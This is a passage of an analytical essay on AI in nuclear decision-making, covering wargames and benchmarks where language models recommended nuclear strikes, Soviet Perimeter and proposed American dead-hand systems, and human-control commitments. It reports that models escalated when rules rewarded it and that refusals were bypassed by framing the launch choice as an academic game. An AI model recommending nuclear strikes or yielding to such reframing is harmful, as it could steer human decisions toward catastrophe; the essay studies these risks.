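Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that has helped to restrain human leaders, but the rules offer a simpler explanation for part of what happened. More aggressive actions gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a concession could only bring a model closer to defeat. Deaths did not affect who won. A country that launched an all-out attack while its opponent did not could win outright, and two games ended on the last turn with a decisive nuclear strike. Threats against cities also gained much more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one.

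The prompts also encouraged escalation. One told the models that the side to strike first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". Another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that all options must be considered when the alternative was national destruction. The games with deadlines included both prompts, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

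A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals include 46 accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. These were about 7% of the roughly 650 choices the models made. The objection is fair for the lower levels of escalation, where Payne does not separate accidents from choices. It is weaker for all-out war, because he says that two of the three cases were accidents.

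The games are still useful evidence. Claude and Gemini responded very differently to the same warning under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain all of the models' behavior. The games also share features with real crises, including deadlines, bad intelligence and leaders who fear losing power. The study shows that some models will recommend nuclear strikes when a situation seems to reward striking, but its percentages are not estimates of how often a model would do so in a real crisis.

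### Other tests give different answers

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's experiment exactly, but related tests have had different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They expected escalation because of the work by Rivera and Payne, but in their first game the countries avoided war over several turns, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations.

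*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project by CSIS and the company Scale AI, was a much larger test. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, half of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They put each prompt to each model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

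Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The rates of nuclear use look far lower than Payne's partly because they are shares of answers, not games. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 choices. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45% of games would include at least one. This assumes that the choices are independent, but in a real crisis one strike makes another more likely.

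The models' inconsistency may matter more than their average answers. When the researchers asked the same question about escalation five times, with the options in a different order each time, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once. Two officers could therefore ask the same program the same question and receive opposite advice. Consistency would not guarantee caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often.

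The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about four points for two others. It did not significantly change the rate for the remaining five.

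The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict over an invented resource and changed only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered once the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore weak protection if a user can avoid them by describing the request differently.

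### What a game can show about a real crisis

Human players also start nuclear wars in games. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange that killed about half a billion people, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of an imaginary nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to end a war. But Reid Pauly found from the records of American wargames from 1958 to 1972 that the officials who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

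Those people knew that nobody would die, and Payne's models may also have treated the scenario as a game, so the absence of real stakes is a problem with all wargames. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human experts. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 31% for North Korea indicates recklessness or is close to what experts would have said.

The tests also put models in a role that no government proposes to give them. Payne told Axios that no one is giving "a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often. The risk is that a model's suggestion changes what a person decides, for example by making a nuclear threat seem like a routine option. A model that mentions such a threat in one answer out of five could have some influence, even if the person usually ignores it.

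A better test would give officers the same simulated crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare what they order. The student experiment with 113 people and an imaginary North Korean attack was a small step in that direction. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to examine how people and models decide together. They also want studies to test the complete system an organisation would use, because its instructions, documents and tools may make a model behave differently from the version they studied.

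## Automatic nuclear retaliation: designs and arguments

An officer who takes an AI's advice still has to give the order. An automatic retaliation system would fire nuclear weapons without that order, or would authorize someone far down the chain of command to give it. People use "dead hand" and "doomsday machine" for several designs, which differ in what has to go wrong before they start a war by mistake.

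### Three designs

The simplest design launches missiles as soon as satellites and radars report an incoming attack. This amounts to launch on warning without the president, and one convincing false alarm could start a war. It would also remove the little human checking that launch on warning allows. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that launch on warning already forces people to assess information and decide in a way that is "almost automatic", with little or no time to recognise an error.

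A more cautious design launches only if sensors detect nuclear explosions on home territory and the leaders have gone silent. A false radar track cannot set it off, because a mistaken launch requires two things to go wrong together. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sensors wrongly report explosions, and a 1 in 100 chance that the link to the leaders fails while they are alive. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But a single cyberattack could cause both. One warhead exploding by accident near the capital could also meet both conditions, since the sensors would correctly detect the explosion and the link to the leaders could fail. The real risk could then be much closer to 1 in 100.

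The last design makes the same checks, then gives a surviving officer the authority and equipment to launch, so a human still makes the decision.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that once weapons have been launched, people will probably delegate many later decisions, perhaps including further nuclear use. By that standard, an automated launch on warning is unacceptable, but one after nuclear explosions might be tolerable. The standard only helps if the machine correctly detects that a nuclear war has begun.

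### How Perimeter works

The best-known dead hand is the Soviet system Perimeter. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a high-level Soviet commission studied how to fight a nuclear war in the late 1960s and recommended absorbing an attack before retaliating. Soviet planners considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. A country that waits must still be able to order retaliation after its capital is destroyed. In August 1974, according to missilery.info, the government told the Yuzhnoye design bureau to develop a missile carrying a powerful radio transmitter that could broadcast the launch order in flight.

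Podvig describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. In peacetime, the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. When the early-warning system reports an attack, a duty officer sets up a conference call with the leaders. They can send a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order. It also authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order if certain conditions are met.
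3. If the leaders survive, they wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on their territory, and then decide. They can choose not to retaliate, for example if a single explosion looks like an accident.
4. If the leaders fall silent, the reserve post has to confirm the explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
5. The reserve post issues the launch order.
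6. Command missiles take off and transmit the order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* in 2009, on how the system would work. If the link to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down on the assumption that someone in charge was alive. If the link was dead, authority would pass to whoever was in the bunker, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

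Leaders can send the preliminary command on an uncertain warning and then wait, because it does not launch anything. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect the system, made a similar point to Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Perimeter may therefore have made a war started by a false warning less likely, because a leader who trusts it has less reason to fire before the missiles land. It also added the danger that people or machines in a bunker could launch without the leaders.

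### Whether anyone is in the bunker

Sources disagree about the fifth step. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers at the controls, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes one man with a launch button. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

Others think the system may have had no crew to make the decision. In 1993, Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said publicly that Russia had a machine that could retaliate after its leaders were dead. The Independent reported that specialists consulted by The New York Times thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. Former Soviet officials gave an American contractor conflicting answers in interviews that *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*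 (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) helped make public. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored a trigger that would fire the command missiles when sensors detected light, shock waves or radiation, but had abandoned it as too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the military had deployed the trigger, to be switched on only in a crisis.

The best evidence that Soviet nuclear retaliation was not fully automated is a 1985 memo quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that officials were paying too little attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Belyakov was in a position to know whether such a system existed, and he would hardly have made this complaint if it did. Soviet leaders could have changed their minds later, but Podvig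 concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that Soviet command never operated this way.

Some of the confusion may come from mixing up automatic execution of a launch order with an automatic decision to give one. Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by the local crews, since the command missiles signal to them directly. Someone at the reserve post still has to decide to give the order.

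Perimeter's present condition is even less clear. It entered service in 1985 according to West Hawaii Today (2012), or in 1986 according to the Russian defence ministry, as cited in Ryabikhin's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin also repeats a claim that AI software now runs the centre of the system, but he calls it unconfirmed and says the system's capabilities are unknown. In 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020). That shows an intention to modernise, but not whether a person still has to trigger a launch.

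### The case for an American version

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States should consider a dead hand of its own. They start from the claim that new weapons leave the president less time to respond. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, while an engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also point to cruise missiles that radar can barely detect, and to Russia's Avangard glider and Poseidon underwater drone.

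O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that most of these weapons change little. He notes that over a long distance, a glider such as Avangard is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time to act. Poseidon could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Missiles fired from submarines off the coast threaten Washington, but they did during the Cold War too. O'Brien says less about fast cruise missiles, which better support Lowther and McGiffin's argument.

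Another problem with the examples is that a faster computer cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. Only a system that waited for explosions would work against such an attack. Yet Lowther and McGiffin say their system would go well beyond a dead man's switch like Perimeter, because it would choose a response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Their design could therefore fire on a warning, although they borrow the name of the more cautious Soviet system.

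Their next premise is that an attacker who expects to paralyse American command may be tempted to strike. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so even a false belief that the United States could not retaliate would be dangerous. This is true, but submarines already make that belief much harder to hold. O'Brien points out that some missile submarines are always at sea, beyond the reach of an attack on their bases.

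Lowther and McGiffin's worry is most reasonable for submarines, because they need orders, but the authority to give those orders can pass to other people. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, spare communication links and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, which would give the president more hours in the air to decide. He also suggests letters of last resort, which British submarines carry. In these letters, the prime minister tells the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. A captain could misjudge whether that has happened, but would have days to check, unlike a machine built to save minutes.

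Lowther and McGiffin consider relying on retaliation after an attack, but object that it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike, and that the United States would have to rebuild its plans around harder targets such as missiles on trucks and trains. The need to rebuild plans is a fair objection, but the deaths are a weaker one, because automatic retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight either. It would save those people only if it deterred the attack or destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

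They dislike the other alternatives as well. The United States could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals so that equal fear made both sides more willing to negotiate, but one country's refusal would wreck any agreement. The AI system is their fourth option, and they are less sure of it than their title suggests. They write that AI is "no panacea" and that what the United States chooses is not their main concern. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button, which is a fair description of the system but leaves out their hesitation.

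Lowther and McGiffin's last premise is that a machine could do the job. The president would approve responses beforehand, and the system would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and send the order. They admit that it could not learn by playing millions of games, as the champion Go program did. O'Brien adds that a Go board is at least always visible. Before a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it might destroy or hack the sensors and the links behind them. The machine would then have to interpret the loss of data. If it treated the loss as a sign of attack, it might fire because of a broken cable. If it was built to ignore such losses, O'Brien asks how it would do better than the people it replaced.

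### A president's choices, made in advance

About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin set out a more detailed plan in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after taking office, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the pre-chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the closest match and authorise that response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy it was on.

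They say this gives AI no authority to decide, because the president has already decided. The manual mode has merit because, by their account, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and could face the decision for the first time in a real crisis. A few days of calm thought beforehand would be an improvement.

The automatic mode depends on a rule for deciding which of the attacks the president has considered is "closest" to the real one. Suppose five facts describe an attack, such as who fired and how many missiles are coming, and each fact has four possible values. That makes 1,024 different attacks, and at ten minutes each the president would need about 171 hours to consider them all. No president will do that, so the real attack will probably not match any the president considered. The programmers who wrote the rule would then, in effect, have made part of the decision years earlier,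 without knowing who was attacking or why.

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several algorithms of different design assess the same data, and to require a person to step in if they disagree. Like Depp and Scharre's pair of AI systems, this could cut false alarms, but it would also miss real attacks. If three algorithms each recognised 95% of real attacks, and their failures were unrelated, all three would agree on only about 86%. In the other 14%, the system would wait for a human, even though a dead hand is meant for situations in which the humans might already be dead.

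### A machine cannot lose its nerve

Another argument for automation is that an attacker might count on human leaders not to retaliate. Once enemy missiles have destroyed a country, retaliating would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back, so a surviving leader might decide against it. Slate, discussing the film *Dr. Strangelove*, notes that an automated system would retaliate even if the leaders were dead or "had second thoughts".

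The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader in a nuclear crisis can gain by giving up some control, so that war might follow even if nobody would choose it. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The same logic applies when two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

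In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation. His Doomsday Machine was a computer wired to bombs that would kill everyone on Earth if the Soviet Union took an action specified in advance. It was a frightening, simple and credible deterrent, but Kahn thought it unacceptable because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill far too many people. He meant it partly as a warning against taking deterrence to its logical conclusion.

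An example with invented numbers shows how the threat is supposed to work. Suppose a country gains 1 by standing firm in a dispute and loses 5 if it suffers a nuclear strike. If giving way removes all danger, the country should give way when the chance of a strike is above 20%. It thinks its rival's leader would carry out the threat 10% of the time, so it stands firm. The leader then announces that a machine is in charge. The country thinks there is only a 30% chance that this is true, but it expects a real machine to fire 90% of the time. The chance of a strike is now 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%, so the country gives way. The announcement can therefore work even on an enemy who thinks it is probably false.

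If both countries make such announcements and mean them, neither can swerve.

An automated retaliation system can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Belyakov's memo proposed the system "with a notification to the adversary", so he had understood this. But the Soviet government never explained its nuclear command procedures to the United States, according to Podvig, and most people learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Lowther and McGiffin say that the United States did find out, and signalled in response that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, the system may have deterred direct attacks on those leaders. But its main use was probably to reassure Soviet leaders, who would have known that retaliation did not depend on their survival.

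A government that announced such a machine would also have trouble convincing its enemies. To prove that the machine works, it would have to reveal something about the sensors and rules, which would help an enemy fool it. Enemies also have reason to doubt even a sincere announcement, because they know a leader is best off when everyone believes the machine is in charge but he has a hidden off switch.

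### What British voters and MPs said

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the credibility argument with three survey experiments in Britain. They were more interested in aggression than defence. Few people doubt that a country would answer a nuclear attack on its own cities, so automation adds less to that threat's credibility. A threat to start a nuclear war over a conquest is much harder to believe, so automation might help it more. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a summary for general readers, they contrast this aggressive use with Perimeter, which they regard as defensive.

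In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

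The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British adults. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use if NATO defied it 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to defy the threat, and 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group. But they also put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back, more than 13 points higher. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to, and think people's views on these subjects were already too strong to change much.

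The text for the automated version had stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. That wording might have exaggerated the effect, so the researchers removed it, along with the matching sentence about Putin, and repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 adults. Nearly all the main results held, except that the difference in willingness to back down, though in the same direction, was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

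An October 2024 survey of 117 members of the British Parliament compared two versions of a Russian threat, one automated and one not. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. However, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, and they did not think an accident was significantly more likely when the threat was automated.

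This result fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they find the machine's threat more believable, since the MPs backed down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both are possible, but the result could also be due to chance. The MPs answered three main questions, and if automation had no effect and the answers were unrelated, there would be about a 6% chance of a difference this strong on at least one of them.

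A country gains from giving way only if that makes a nuclear strike less likely. In the public's answers, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Russia by about 12 points and of complying by about 13, so backing down reduced the perceived danger no more with a machine in control than with Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could still push people to give way. That may be true psychologically, but it would be a sound reason only if people expected Russia to switch the machine off afterwards.

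Part of the effect may also come from a difference in what would trigger a response. In the shared text, Putin would respond if NATO attacked his forces in Estonia. In the automated version, the computer would respond if NATO launched a missile or deployed strike aircraft. These broader conditions are more likely to be met, whoever controls the response.

No survey could settle how governments would behave. Intelligence agencies would rarely be certain that such a machine was on, and the researchers call for work on that uncertainty. A prime minister would hear from generals and allies, might try to disable the machine, and would be risking real cities. The experiments also asked only the people under threat, so they don't directly show whether a Russian leader would agree to give up control.

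### When a machine would reduce the risk of war

An automatic system might prevent some deliberate attacks by deterring them, and it might start some wars by mistake. If both kinds of war are equally bad, it makes nuclear war less likely only when:

yearly chance of a mistaken launch < yearly chance of a deliberate attack × share of those attacks the machine would prevent

This comparison counts only the mistaken launches that the machine would add to those people would have made. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.1% a year and the machine would halve it. The machine then lowers that chance by 0.05 percentage points a year, so it reduces the overall risk only if it adds fewer than one mistaken launch every 2,000 years. The table shows how much the answer depends on these invented numbers.

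| Yearly chance of attack | Share the machine prevents | Mistaken launches must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | one in 2,000 years |
| 0.1% | 5% | one in 20,000 years |
| 10%, during a crisis | 50% | one in 20 years |

The second row is closer to the American position if submarines already deter nearly everyone who can be deterred. The third row supports Lowther and McGiffin's plan to use automatic mode only in a crisis, because there would be more attacks to prevent for each year the machine is on. But false alarms could also be more frequent in a crisis, so the machine's peacetime error rate would be a poor guide to its error rate then.

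As with a warning system, no ordinary test could show that a machine meets even the 2,000-year standard, because engineers would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch to be 95% confident. They could run 1,000 copies for six years instead, but copies that receive the same data will make the same mistakes, so the test would provide little more evidence than running one copy. Simulations can cover thousands of years, but they include only the faults that someone thought of, and nobody had planned for a training exercise to appear on live warning screens, as happened in 1979.

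Soviet designers had an even stricter target. One later told Podvig that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could only have reached such a figure by calculating it from the failure rates of parts they understood. They also studied how many people should take part in the decision, so they did not rely on equipment alone.

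Defenders of automation can fairly answer that nobody has proved human control safe either. There has been no mistaken launch in the 66 years since the false alarm of 1960, but by the same arithmetic this only shows, with 95% confidence, that such launches happen less than once every 22 years on average. The chance of a deliberate attack and the share of such attacks that a machine would prevent are no easier to measure. A government could therefore adopt or reject a dead hand without learning whether it had chosen correctly.

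A state without a dead hand could keep more submarines at sea, build spare command posts and set a clear line of succession. These measures would also make an attacker expect retaliation, and a person would still have to launch any missile. A dead hand would add deterrence only against attacks that these measures would not deter, and there could be very few of those.

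## Commitments and safeguards that keep people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said publicly that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Some of these statements cover only the final order, while others could cover every step from the first warning onwards.

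| Who | When | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
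| China | November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible |
| India | February 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by its top leaders |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

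Pakistan has said that it supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

The August 2022 promise is one of the broadest. It covers the work that informs a president's decision, which includes satellites, warning teams and planning software, so it could require people at every step. The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024 covers only the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons.

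Even the broad American promise allows a lot of AI use. Two months before the United States repeated that promise in May 2026, the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control of AI weapons important. But it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The terms are vague, but a state that rejects all of them also avoids any obligation that uses them. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", a judgement about today's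 technology that could change.

Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons have a different objection to these promises, which is that praising human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues report that, because of such objections, the United States left the principle of human control out of the declaration on military AI that it asked other states to support in 2023.

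### Laws, votes and a failed conference

In the 2025 defence act, Congress set out the principle that people must act to carry out a nuclear order, but this principle does not cover warning or planning. In 2023, members of both chambers introduced a stricter bill to ban spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human judgement and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed them, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

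The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. A year later it adopted another, calling for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, again by a large majority but with the United States and Russia opposed. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the votes mainly show that the two largest nuclear powers do not want other countries to set the rules.

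The members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons, met for four weeks in spring 2026 to review it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on, which suggests that AI was not the reason. According to a critical account by InDepthNews, negotiators had already dropped the text on AI in nuclear command, which Russia alone had opposed in earlier drafts, so an agreed document would have added nothing on AI.

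### What the US–China talks have produced

In September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, that the governments were still setting up the channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

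The main result so far is an oral understanding. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the first, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would rule out the automatic mode of a ship's Phalanx gun. In the second, no "major military operation" may begin without a human, so a general could approve a week of air strikes and let software choose every target. Seven weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans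 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which fits the second version much better.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said nobody would have to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). None of the commitments listed in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) concerns AI.

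### Promises that outsiders cannot check

A government could keep every promise in the table and still leave its leader with little effective control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should work these out first.

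A clear definition would still be hard to enforce. A US-Soviet treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers cannot yet examine a model and prove to other experts what it will do. No government would let a rival read its nuclear software, because the rival might find a way to attack it. Programmers could also change the software after the inspectors had left.

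Hardware is easier to check. Su and colleagues cite permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, as an example of past cooperation between nuclear powers. An inspector might be able to confirm that a missile cannot launch until two people turn their keys. That would be useful protection against a machine launching the missile by itself, but the inspector would learn nothing about the software behind the warning those two people were acting on.

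### A numerical limit on risk

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that governments should promise a result instead of a procedure. They suggest, for example, keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year, with or without AI. They say that promising to keep a human in the loop creates false security, because people can trust a faulty system too much or ignore a sound one.

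Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to list the safety equipment that a reactor must have. After a major study in 1975, and especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they increasingly estimated how likely each kind of accident was. By 1986, they had set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. The regulators illustrated this approach with a rule for skydivers that would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but would not say how.

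Engineers calculate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI falsely reports a missile attack once every ten years. The backup system misses the error 1 time in 100, officers fail to check the original data 1 time in 20, and a president who gets the false warning orders a launch 1 time in 1,000. The yearly risk from this fault is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20 million, which is within the limit. If the officers come to trust the AI and fail to check half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 2 million, five times the limit. Both cases would satisfy the usual promise to keep a human in the loop.

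Nobody has good numbers to put into this method. Engineers know from long experience how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but nobody knows how often presidents respond to false warnings by launching. By the rule used earlier for a dead hand, engineers would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. The reactor record also gives some reason for caution. Large releases occurred at Chernobyl and Fukushima within roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, a rate far higher than one per million reactor-years. Those plants did not operate under the American target, but their designers had not expected such accidents.

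Saltini and Pan concede that the risk may be impossible to calculate, or too high even at its lowest. They argue that governments would then at least have learned that their promises were inadequate. That is reasonable, but a government could also choose favourable numbers and declare its system safe. Rivals could not check the calculation, because its inputs would be secret. The method is therefore more useful within a government than in a treaty. A state has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch, and it can use an event tree to identify which safeguard to improve first.

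### Rules about what machines do

Su and colleagues describe several other options. States could ban autonomous nuclear weapons, and the ban might have to cover any uncrewed vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. They could also hold AI in nuclear systems to stricter safety standards, build in a means of shutting it down, or agree on how their machines must behave near each other. Su and colleagues consider a new forum for these measures unrealistic and expect more from existing meetings and bilateral talks.

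A ban on autonomous weapons would be as hard to check as the promises. Rules about behaviour are easier to enforce, because rivals can see whether a machine follows them. In the invented strait, A's and B's boats started a fight at 499 metres. A rule that uncrewed boats stay two kilometres apart might have prevented it, and each side could have checked the distance by radar without seeing the other's code.

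Such rules have a decent record. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another at sea, and the agreement is widely credited with making encounters safer. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over whether the Americans could be there, but violations of this kind are at least visible.

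### Separate warnings and slower decisions

A government could also keep AI out of one of its warning channels. For example, machine learning might process the satellite data while simple, fixed software processed the radar data, and officers would report an attack only if both channels showed one. This requires no treaty, and a state would gain nothing by cheating on its own safeguard. However, the government would need a second set of software and staff, and it would be more likely to miss a real attack.

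However, the channels must fail for different reasons, which is hard to ensure even when they are built separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran each version a million times. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been unrelated. In the event tree, a backup that shared half of the AI's errors would raise the risk from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 400,000.

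Countries could also share their warnings of attack. Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case computers misread the date and produced false alarms. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

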